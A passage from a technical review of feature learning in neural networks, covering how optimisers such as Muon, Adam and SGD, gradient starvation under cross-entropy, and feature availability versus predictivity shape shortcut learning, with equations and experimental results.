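Earlier work had suggested that the optimiser affects which feature a network learns faster. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits, where each digit had its usual colour in 99 per cent of the training images. Colour was a shortcut feature, one that works on the training data but fails on some new inputs. They compared Muon with two optimisers that rescale the gradient in other ways. All three gave nearly perfect accuracy on digits in their usual colour, but Muon gave better accuracy on digits in the opposite colour, especially early in training. The strongest directions of variation in these images encoded colour, and weaker ones encoded digit shape.

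Muon also did better than SGD on three harder tasks, measured by accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut. In the first, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matched the label, while the digit, which was the shortcut, matched it 95 per cent of the time. The second task was to classify how two sentences relate, with negation words as the shortcut, and the third was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. In a smaller test, a network trained with gradient descent learned to separate plants from animals before it learned finer categories, as in the semantic model of Saxe and colleagues. With Muon, it learned both at more similar speeds.

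These findings are compatible with the digit-and-pixel experiment. The shortcut was the stronger feature in the coloured digits and the weaker one in the images with a faint pixel. Learning features at equal rates favours the weaker feature in both cases, whether or not that feature keeps working on new inputs. The pixel experiment therefore contradicts only the broader claim that SGD's preference for strong features is a disadvantage whenever the training data contain a shortcut.

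### Seven domains that share one rule

Equal rates can also prevent useful spillover. Dragutinović and colleagues showed this with a linear network that had seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain represented the same four items with its own set of vectors. Each domain had its own input or output layer, but all shared one hidden layer. The task was to map each item to a fixed output vector that was the same across domains.

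Training used only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output domains. Both SGD and spectral descent fitted these perfectly. The SGD network produced the correct outputs for the other 35 pairings, but the spectral descent network did poorly on them because it had memorised each training pairing separately. The hidden layer used about four directions after SGD, as many as the task requires, and many more after spectral descent.

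Under gradient descent, a direction in the hidden layer that serves every domain has a larger gradient than one that serves a single pairing, because the gradients from all 14 training pairings add up. Early growth is exponential, so the shared direction soon outgrows the others. Spectral descent removes this advantage by discarding the size of the combined gradient.

The researchers found a similar difference in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It was trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, it also learned to count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but it did not with Muon or Adam, another common optimiser. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy loss, when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal activities,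 and when they added the fully connected layers that normally follow attention. Standard language models include some form of all three, so this experiment is weak evidence about them.

### Batch noise can restore the order

Jacobs and Burkholz later replied that the full-batch law omits an important part of normal training, the random difference between the gradient of a small batch and the gradient for all the data. This noise averages out in the expected update of gradient descent, but not in that of spectral descent, which applies the sign operation to the noisy gradient.

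Suppose that a mode's true remaining error is λ − θ and that the batch adds random noise to it. If the error is much larger than the noise, the sum almost always has the correct sign and the expected update is close to 1. If the error is small compared with the noise, the sum has the wrong sign almost half the time, and most of the updates cancel. The expected update is the probability of a positive sign minus the probability of a negative one. For normally distributed noise, this turns the growth law into

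dθ/dt = √θ · erf((λ − θ) / √(2σ²ℒ))

Here ℒ is the current loss, σ²ℒ is the variance of the noise, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. On the straight part, the update is proportional to the error, as in gradient descent. The table gives expected updates for errors of 4 and 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Expected update for an error of 4 | Expected update for an error of 1 | Ratio |
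|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 3.9 |

With enough noise, and after a change of time scale, the law becomes dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ). Starting from θ = 0.01, the mode with λ = 4 is half learned at time 0.83 and the mode with λ = 1 at time 1.56, so the network again learns the stronger mode first. When the stronger mode is half learned, the network has already learned 23 per cent of the weaker one, compared with 4 per cent under gradient descent, so the separation is weaker. Adding layers increases the separation, and in the limit of many layers the noisy law matches the two-layer law for gradient descent. The argument does not require normally distributed noise and holds even for some distributions with infinite variance.

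In a small matrix-reconstruction task, Muon learned five modes together when each batch contained all the data, and one after another when each batch contained a single example. The order was clearer than the noisy law predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this is because they model the noise as even across all directions, while real batch noise is concentrated in a few.

Noise can also change the final solution. In another experiment, a 20-layer linear network was trained on 40 examples, each with 100 inputs, of which only five mattered. The optimiser was sign descent, which is what spectral descent reduces to in this kind of network. Full-batch training fitted the examples but spread weight over many irrelevant inputs, whereas training on one example at a time recovered the five that mattered.

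For larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses. When they trained DeiT-small, an image transformer, on the ImageNet photographs with Muon, smaller batches led to lower effective rank. In the matrices that determine where the model attends, effective rank rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest batches to the largest. The effect was much smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters, where total effective rank rose by 0.6 per cent, from 42,928 with batches of 256 to 43,182 with batches of 1,024. When they raised the step size along with the batch size, the increase was only 0.3 per cent.

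These measurements fit the theory but do not test it directly, since they describe the trained networks and not the order in which features developed. The language model also saw the same amount of text in every run, so larger batches meant fewer updates. In the experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues, the digit-and-pixel network still came to favour the pixel under Muon with batches of 64, and the routing network still memorised its pairings under spectral descent with batches of 14. Small batches alone evidently do not always add enough noise, or the right kind of noise, to reproduce SGD's behaviour.

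### Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models before Muon, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Without the running averages, it becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. Adam therefore equalises the size of updates across individual weights, while Muon equalises it across patterns that span a whole matrix.

This difference affects overshadowing. In the one-layer model, the learning rates of 0.3 for cross and 0.1 for red come from the squares of their input strengths. Sign descent increases both weights equally, so each feature's value grows in proportion to its input strength, not the square. Cross ends with 0.63 and red with 0.37, a more even division than the 0.75 and 0.25 under gradient descent and Muon.

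Experiments show a similar tendency in nonlinear networks. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Every zero had a red patch in the corner, and every one and two had a green patch. When they swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was 86 per cent after training with Adam and 66.6 per cent after SGD. They also trained networks on the images that place a digit above a car or truck. On the worst-performing combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 14.17 per cent with Adam and 0.81 per cent with SGD. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 84.66 and 71.04 per cent, so both networks had learned much more about the vehicles than their original outputs reflected.

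Adam was closer to Muon than to SGD in these tests. It eventually matched Muon on the digit-and-vehicle images and outperformed it on the sentence pairs. It also shares Muon's weakness, doing worse than SGD when the shortcut was a faint pixel. According to the study of Adam, a preference for simple features can improve accuracy on data that resemble the training set.

### Rules, shortcuts and irrelevant inputs

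Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, compared three optimisers (SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon) on several artificial tasks and found no fixed ranking. They use "memory" to mean fitting the particular training samples and "logic" to mean learning a relation that holds for new ones. The tasks do not test the storage of facts.

In one task, the correct label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals. A single stronger cue agreed with the label in about 90 per cent of training examples but only half of test examples. The network trained with Muon relied on this shortcut most. When the cue was wrong, accuracy was 24.72 per cent with Muon, 35.68 with SGD and 38.25 with Adam. Reversing the cue changed 74.14 per cent of the Muon network's predictions. With the cue removed from training, all three optimisers reached about 80 per cent, so the network could learn the majority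 vote when the cue was absent.

This result may not contradict the idea that Muon helps weaker features. The task has only two classes, so in a linear model the cue and the votes would all belong to one mode, and Muon does not equalise features within a mode. Adam works on individual weights, so it could still reduce the cue's advantage. Zhang and Liu did not test this explanation, and their networks were nonlinear.

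Muon did best in a task with three patterns, some more common than others. On the rarest, which made up 10 per cent of the examples, accuracy was 67.56 per cent with Muon, 55.58 with SGD and 55.96 with Adam. Zhang and Liu then froze the weights that connected irrelevant background inputs to the network, but left the inputs in place. Accuracy rose to between 84 and 89 per cent for all three optimisers, and Muon's lead disappeared. Muon's advantage on the rare pattern therefore depended on how the network adapted to irrelevant inputs, as well as on how fast it learned the pattern.

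In another task with irrelevant inputs, accuracy on the hardest group of examples stayed close to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, with all 20 optimiser configurations. Freezing the weights from the irrelevant inputs raised it to about 70 per cent with each of the three main optimisers.

SGD did best when the label was the product of many signs, each positive or negative. Predicting this label requires every sign, because no smaller group gives any information about it. With ten signs, accuracy was 84.78 per cent with SGD, 78.14 with Adam and 74.96 with Muon. With 13 or more, accuracy was close to chance for all three. Tuning may partly explain Muon's lower accuracy, because its best step size for seven to twelve signs was always the smallest that Zhang and Liu tried.

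## Gradient starvation: a quickly learned feature removes the signal for another

The loss function, like the optimiser, affects how features compete. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) used a small example in *Gradient Starvation* to show how this loss can leave a network relying on one feature when two are available.

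Researchers trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. In one version, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, they shifted the points slightly so a straight line could separate the classes with a gap of 0.1. The network then learned a nearly straight boundary that depended almost entirely on horizontal position, even though vertical position still carried information about the class.

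Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, the Adam optimiser, a different architecture or dropout, which switches off random units during training. The straight boundary also ran very close to the points, so a small disturbance could push a point across it.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

Let the two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the network's output. The margin m = y f(x) is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and a gradient-descent step changes the parameters by

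Δθ = η y α ∇f(x), where α = 1/(1 + e^m)

This has the same form as the update for squared error, with yα in place of the error y − f(x). Here α is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Because α multiplies the whole update, once one feature has brought an example to a margin of 5, the update from that example for every other feature is about 1 per cent of its initial size. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) proves that the gradient from a whole group of examples vanishes in this way as the network becomes confident about them.

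Since α never reaches zero, starvation slows learning but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example of red crosses, suppose the learning rates are 0.3 for cross and 0.1 for red. Under cross-entropy, both values grow without limit, but cross accounts for three quarters of the total, as in ordinary overshadowing. After 1,000 small steps, red has a value of about 1.5, compared with 4.6 if it had appeared alone.

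### Frequent features and rare ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term gradient starvation for a competition between frequent and rare features. In their model, every example of one class contains feature A, a fraction p of them also contain feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. They proved that the network then gives an input containing only B a probability of at most

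1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^p)

If B appears in a tenth of the examples and training continues to 99.99 per cent confidence, this limit is 72 per cent. If B appears in one example in a hundred, the limit is 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. B's contribution to the output is at most p times A's, because B gains value only from the examples that contain it, and A has already reduced α in those examples.

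Most of the harm to B's learning comes from B sharing its examples with A. Rarity alone would do much less. In a one-layer model, if B appeared by itself in a tenth as many examples as A, the network would still classify B's examples with about 99.9 per cent confidence by the time its confidence on A's examples reached 99.99 per cent.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these images perfectly classified new images altered in the same way, but was right on only 43.2 per cent of unaltered ones. They concluded that brightness, which was present in every image, had starved less frequent features such as whiskers. But brightness is also much easier to extract than whiskers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of frequency. It also tested only the network's outputs. The hidden layers may also have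 kept features that the outputs hardly used, as happened in the digit-and-pixel experiment.

### Feature strength and the starvation theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues replaced frequency with a more general measure of strength. Their theory makes three simplifying assumptions: the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, there are two classes, and only two features interact. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) for the training examples. Multiplying each row by its label and applying the singular value decomposition gives

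YΦ = U S Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, which in this theory means a direction in parameter space. Its singular value sⱼ is the feature's strength, and column j of U gives the feature's weight in each example. The network's response to the feature is the sum of the margins, multiplied by these weights:

zⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼ mᵢ

The response is roughly a feature's value totaled over the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if increasing s₁² lowers the final value of z₂.

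The two features are at right angles in parameter space, so an update along one does not directly change the response to the other. They interact because they occur in the same examples and share α, so starvation is competition rather than spillover. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) rules out spillover more explicitly by assuming that the core feature and the misleading one have separate parameters. The tangent kernel is then the sum of two kernels, one for each feature.

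To find the final responses, Pezeshki and colleagues add weight decay, a penalty of (c/2)‖θ‖² on the parameters. At the optimum the penalty exactly balances the gradient of the loss, so

cθ = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Multiplying by YΦ gives the margins:

m = (1/c) U S² Uᵀ α

The matrix U S² Uᵀ usually has non-zero entries off its diagonal, so each example's margin depends on the α of other examples, and a change in s₁ affects all of them. The examples separate only if all features are equally strong or each feature occurs in a single example. Pezeshki and colleagues start from the second case and let two features overlap slightly in two examples. They prove that if s₁² > s₂², then

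dz₂/ds₁² < 0

Strengthening the stronger feature therefore weakens the final response to the other feature. They also simulated a case with more overlap, in which the entries of U had magnitudes 0.8 and 0.6 and s₂ stayed at 2. Solving the equations for this case with c = 1 gives the following responses.

| Strength of feature 1 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.21 |
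| 4 | 2.76 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.16 |

Feature 2 is equally strong in every row, yet the response to it falls by about a quarter.

Squared error does not produce this effect. With a target margin of 1 and the same weight decay, the response to feature j is sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + c) times the sum of column j of U, so it does not depend on the other feature's strength. Human-named features such as "red" and "cross" can still overshadow each other under squared error, because they can lie along the same direction.

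The theorem describes only the solution that training reaches. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that the theorem does not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. The proof also relies on approximations that hold when the overlap is small and the network is confident.

Another limitation is that the theorem does not separate a feature's availability (how easily a network can use it) from its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label). A feature's strength is large if it affects the output strongly or appears in many examples. Strength does not depend on the labels, because multiplying rows by 1 or −1 leaves the singular values unchanged. But in the theorem's set-up, feature 1 indicates the correct label in both examples, while feature 2 indicates the wrong label in one of them, so the stronger feature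 is also the more predictive one. Showing that a difference in availability alone can starve a feature requires experiments that vary availability and predictivity separately.

### Penalising outputs instead of weights

The theory suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling. It replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, (c/2) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)². Because the labels are 1 and −1, f(xᵢ)² equals mᵢ², and the total loss on one example becomes

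log(1 + e^(−m)) + (c/2)m²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

cm = 1/(1 + e^m)

This equation contains only the example's own margin, without the matrices U and S that linked the examples under weight decay. If the network has enough parameters to adjust each example's output independently, every example ends with the same margin, regardless of the features' strengths. With c = 0.1, for instance, that margin is about 1.63.

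In the two-feature case above, an output penalty with c = 1 gives responses of 0.56 and 0.08 at every value of s₁. Both are lower than under weight decay, but their ratio stays at 7 to 1. Under weight decay, the ratio is 7 to 1 when the strengths are equal and rises to 23 to 1 when s₁ is 6.

Weight decay penalizes a given amount of weight equally in every direction, which favours strong features because a little weight on them changes the output a lot. The output penalty equals (c/2)‖SVᵀθ‖², so it penalizes weight on strong features more heavily. It also discourages the network from reducing its loss by making ever more confident predictions from a feature it has already learned.

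With this penalty, the network in the crescent example learned a curved boundary even when a straight one was enough. In tests on small photographs, the penalty also increased the size of the disturbance needed to change a classification, without lowering accuracy on undisturbed images.

### Coloured digits and hair colour

Pezeshki and colleagues then tested the penalty on Colored MNIST, in which a network must distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 90 per cent of one part of the training data and 80 per cent of the other, but in only 10 per cent of the test data. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could reach at most 75 per cent accuracy.

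| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation trains a network to rely on features whose relation to the label is the same in both parts of the training data, so it requires a record of which part each image came from. Spectral decoupling reached a similar accuracy without this information.

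The network trained with the penalty still used colour. On blank coloured images, accuracy was 9.4 per cent with either ordinary training or the penalty, so colour usually led both networks to the wrong answer. However, the network trained with the penalty was much less confident in these answers, and when an image also contained a digit, the digit's shape could outweigh its colour.

These results overstate what the method could do in practice, because the researchers chose its settings, including when to start applying the penalty, by measuring accuracy on the test data. They tuned the competing methods the same way. In a web summary also titled *Gradient Starvation*, they call this cheating and advise reading the results only as a probe of what the networks rely on. They noticed that the best time to start the penalty coincided with the onset of ordinary overfitting, which might allow tuning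 without the test data.

Colored MNIST is also a weak test of gradient starvation. Colour agreed with the training labels more often than shape did, so we would expect a network to rely on colour even without starvation.

The second test was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which gender is the shortcut. Only 0.85 per cent of the training images showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.61 per cent accuracy overall but only 40.35 per cent on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.24 per cent and lowered overall accuracy to 91.64 per cent. A method that used gender labels during training had a higher worst-group accuracy of 87.78 per cent.

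For CelebA, the researchers changed the penalty to (c/2)(f(x) − γ)², which pulls outputs towards a target γ instead of zero. They tuned c and γ separately for the two hair colours, choosing the four values that gave the best worst-group accuracy. The method therefore needed gender labels for tuning, though not for training.

### An explanation based on margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a model can come to rely on the shortcut for a different reason. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy makes the weights grow indefinitely, while their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A shortcut with a large input strength needs only a small weight to produce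 a large margin, so this solution can rely on it more than on a core feature that always predicts the label correctly.

They demonstrated this with a core feature of strength 1 that always matched the label, a shortcut of strength 10 that matched it 90 per cent of the time, and 298 inputs of random noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. When they reversed the shortcut's relation to the label, test accuracy was below 40 per cent, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

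A similar case with more noise inputs shows why the shortcut solution needs smaller weights. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1. Using the shortcut requires a weight of about 0.1, but this misclassifies the examples in which the shortcut is wrong. The model can correct these exceptions by putting tiny weights on the noise inputs that happen to distinguish them. With 1,000 examples, 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise inputs, the squared weights of this solution add up to about 0.02, compared with 1 for the core feature. The corrections fit only those training examples, so they do not help with new exceptions.

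Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, also found that shortcuts do the most harm when the network memorises the exceptions to them. It can then reach zero training loss without using the core feature. Their remedy uses predictions on held-out examples to detect memorisation and adjusts the network's outputs accordingly during training.

The starvation theorem does not cover the example of Puli and colleagues, because it assumes that different training examples have nearly unrelated gradients, and in their data any two examples with the same label and shortcut are strongly related. Spectral decoupling still raised test accuracy to 100 per cent, which they attribute to the equal margins that the penalty produces. They prove that a linear model with fewer parameters than training examples can give every example in this task the same margin only if it uses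 just the core feature. Three other losses that they designed to discourage large margins also solved the task.

The two accounts are partly compatible. The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues concerns the final solution under weight decay, which points in nearly the same direction as the max-margin solution when the decay is weak. The accounts differ more on whether the order of learning matters. If a core feature were learned slowly only because another feature had already reduced the error, enough further training could let it catch up. In the linear example of Puli and colleagues, training approaches a solution that favours the shortcut, so further training would not help. The margin account explains that example better, but this does not show that it also better explains a deep network that stops training much earlier.

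Puli and colleagues also retested the penalty on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify birds and the shortcut is the background. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of particular demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, averaged over two runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary, tuned with group labels | Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | Ordinary, tuned without them | Spectral decoupling, tuned without them |
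|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

The penalty helped in every case, including when the researchers had no group labels for tuning. But its advantage on CelebA was less than 9 points, compared with 43 in the original study. The gap narrowed mostly because the baseline was better. Tuning the step size and weight decay raised the result for ordinary training to 72.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark of this kind could perform poorly on another, and that some benchmarks did not meaningfully measure a method's performance.

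### Tracking the gradients directly

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measures the shrinking gradients that the theorem leaves implicit. It reports gradient sizes in different parts of a network that combines images with other kinds of data about linked items. With a single shared loss, the dominant kind of data quickly reduced the error, and the gradient for the weaker image features soon died away. Giving the image features a direct route to the output briefly raised their gradient but did not prevent the decline. Adding a separate loss for each kind of data kept both gradients large.

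This is good evidence for competition through a shared error, since separating the errors removed the effect. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because a gradient also shrinks when a network has finished learning a feature.

Some recent papers use the term "gradient starvation" for features that are learned at different rates without interfering with each other. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to language models that learn grammatical patterns before meaning. It argues that the loss curves more steeply along the directions for syntax, so their gradients are larger and dominate each update. But in the quadratic approximation it uses, the error along each direction shrinks at its own rate, so learning syntax does not slow the learning of semantics. Removing the faster feature would help a starved feature but would not speed up one that is slow by itself.

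### When starvation helps

Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that starvation might partly explain why large networks generalise well. If the most frequent features are enough to classify the data, starving the others keeps the network from learning the peculiarities of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise conjecture that starvation prevents overfitting when the training and test data come from the same source. Starvation does harm when the dominant feature no longer predicts the label. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can predict every move from the arrows, which leaves little error from which to learn chess.

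Şirin and colleagues found that a dominant feature can reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. They studied images in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Networks trained on these images relied mainly on a few low-frequency components, gradual changes in brightness or colour across the picture. Removing such components from both the training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10 points. On the ground images, removing only the lowest-frequency component raised average accuracy across six SGD settings from 69.0 to 76.0 per cent. When the test images also had artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, the gain was up to 40 points.

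Şirin and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced starvation, since the finer features no longer compete with the low-frequency ones. Zhang and Liu's majority-vote task fits the same pattern, because their networks learned the vote well only when the stronger cue was absent. But removing low frequencies also removes shading and camera effects that might mislead a network without starving other features, and the image study did not measure gradients to tell these explanations apart. On the fabric images, removing low frequencies lowered the accuracy of two vision transformers, which depend more on low frequencies than convolutional networks do.

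## Shortcut and core features: how availability competes with predictivity

The starvation theorem does not separate availability from predictivity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which they could set the two independently. They tested whether a network relies on an easily extracted feature more than its predictivity justifies.

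### Two hidden features in a hundred dimensions

Each example begins with a label, 1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z₁ for the shortcut feature and z₂ for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on μ when the label is 1 and on −μ when it is −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the label, so it depends only on that feature's μ. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and set the shortcut's at 0.9 or lower. Within each class, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6.

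The network never receives these numbers directly. The procedure multiplies each one by a random direction of length 1 in a 100-dimensional space and adds the results:

x = α₁z₁w₁ + α₂z₂w₂

The amplification α changes how strongly a feature appears in the input but not how well it predicts the label, so the ratio α₁/α₂ sets the shortcut's relative availability. Nesting also changes availability. It passes one feature's part of the input through a random network of tanh layers before adding it to the other feature's part, and more layers make the feature harder to recover.

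Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, since it carries information. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the best classifier gives z₁ about 0.41 units of weight for every unit on z₂. The researchers therefore tested each network on a 30-by-30 grid of values for the two numbers and calculated

reliance = (1/n)(|Σ ŷ sign(z₁)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z₂)|)

where ŷ is the network's answer, 1 or −1, and n is 900. Reliance is 1 if the answers follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

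### When the less predictive feature wins

Hermann and colleagues trained their standard network, which had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, for 100 passes through 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network preferred the more available one. They found that if the shortcut was amplified enough, the network could prefer it even when the core feature was more predictive. In the example they illustrate, the bias was 0.53.

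The bias measures how much a network relies on the shortcut beyond the optimal amount, not which feature dominates. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal reliance on this grid is about −0.67. A bias of 0.53 would raise a network's reliance to about −0.14, so it would use the two features almost equally instead of using mostly the core feature.

Bias increased with depth when the shortcut had 64 times the core feature's amplification and a predictivity of 0.85. In a test with equal predictivities and an amplification ratio of 32, bias was larger with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones. With a single hidden layer, linear networks stayed fairly close to the optimal classifier, but ReLU networks did not. In the nesting experiment, networks preferred the feature that was easier to recover, even though both features had the same amplification.

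In a linear model, higher availability gives a feature an early advantage that enough training removes. This is consistent with the one-layer rule, under which a feature 64 times as strong gains value 4,096 times as fast. The two features sometimes disagree here, and the network keeps learning the core feature from the resulting errors, as with the red objects without a cross in the earlier example. The nonlinear networks also stopped training after 100 passes, so part of their bias may be because they were still learning the core feature.

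An image version replaced the hidden numbers with the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew, even though both colours predicted the label equally well. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's.

Tests on photographs gave similar results. In Waterbirds, the bird matched the label in 99 per cent of training images, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 became much less accurate on images where bird and background conflicted, whereas an optimal classifier would have changed far less. The same pattern appeared in CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature. Accuracy on conflicting Waterbirds images rose when the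 researchers enlarged the bird, removed the background's colour, added noise to the background or deleted patches of it. Enlarging the bird makes it more available, but deleting background patches leaves the bird unchanged, so the background's availability evidently mattered too.

### Why the bias needs a nonlinear network

Hermann and colleagues analysed the tangent kernel of a very wide two-layer network to explain the contrast between linear and ReLU networks. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that the kernel only rescales, and the network learns a sum of these patterns. The analysis assumes that examples lie very close to their class averages. If a₁ and a₂ are the features' availabilities, the average input is m = (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) for label 1 and −m for label −1.

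In a linear network, the kernel is the ordinary inner product of two inputs, and only one eigenfunction matters, φ(x) = m·x/‖m‖². In a ReLU network, after the researchers replace part of the kernel with a quadratic approximation, there are two:

φ₁(x) = (‖x‖/‖m‖)(1 + cos²θ)/2  and  φ₂(x) = (‖x‖/‖m‖) cos θ

Here θ is the angle between x and m. The first pattern gives x and −x the same output, and the second is the linear one again.

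Suppose one feature becomes slightly more available, which moves the class average from m to m′. The learned function becomes half the sum of φᵢ(x)φᵢ(m′). In the linear network this sum has a single term, so the change multiplies every output by the same constant. Hermann and colleagues compare the old and new functions after adjusting for overall size, so by their measure the linear network is not sensitive to either feature's availability. In the ReLU network, if m′ points in a different direction from m, the two terms change by different factors, which changes their relative weights.

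Rescaling either feature by the same small amount turns m through almost the same angle, so the difference in sensitivity between the features is very small. It first appears in the ninth derivative:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)/‖m‖¹⁸

where ζᵢ is the derivative with respect to the scale of feature i. Only the bracket with the minus sign can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of a and μ. High availability can therefore make up for low predictivity. The table compares this threshold with the weight that the shortcut deserves in the experiment, where the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9.

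| Predictivity of the shortcut | Best weight on the shortcut per unit on the core feature | Availability ratio above which the ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | −0.25 | 2.44 |

The best weight on a weak shortcut can be negative because the two features' errors are correlated, so the shortcut is most useful for cancelling errors in the core feature.

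The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. If two features are equally strong, amplifying one by 10 per cent changes the match between the old and new functions by less than one part in a trillion. The large biases in the experiments must also depend on something else, such as greater depth, changes in the kernel during training, or examples that lie far from their class averages.

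### Simple boundaries and the MNIST–CIFAR images

Amplification and pixel count make a feature more available but do not define availability in general. One proposal is that available features are simple ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. A feature needs one piece if the classes lie on opposite sides of a point, but four if they alternate in five bands.

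Researchers trained networks on data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature could separate the classes with a single threshold, while each of the other 49 needed four. Networks of several kinds used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple feature from training, the networks learned the other 49 and again reached perfect accuracy.

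Networks could also favour a simple input over more predictive ones. In another test, the simple input alone allowed at most 95 per cent accuracy, while any one of the others, now with seven bands each, allowed 100 per cent. The networks still relied only on the simple input and reached about 95 per cent accuracy on new data. Tuning the step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this result.

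Shah and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns a one-cut input while its weights on a three-band input stay close to their starting values. One class occupies the middle band and the other is split between the two outer bands, so both classes have the same average. This probably explains why the weights barely move, since equal averages leave almost no signal in the early gradient.

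Their best-known dataset places a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images. One class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck. A classifier can reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone, but four standard image classifiers trained on the pairs relied entirely on the digits. Randomising the photographs left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged.

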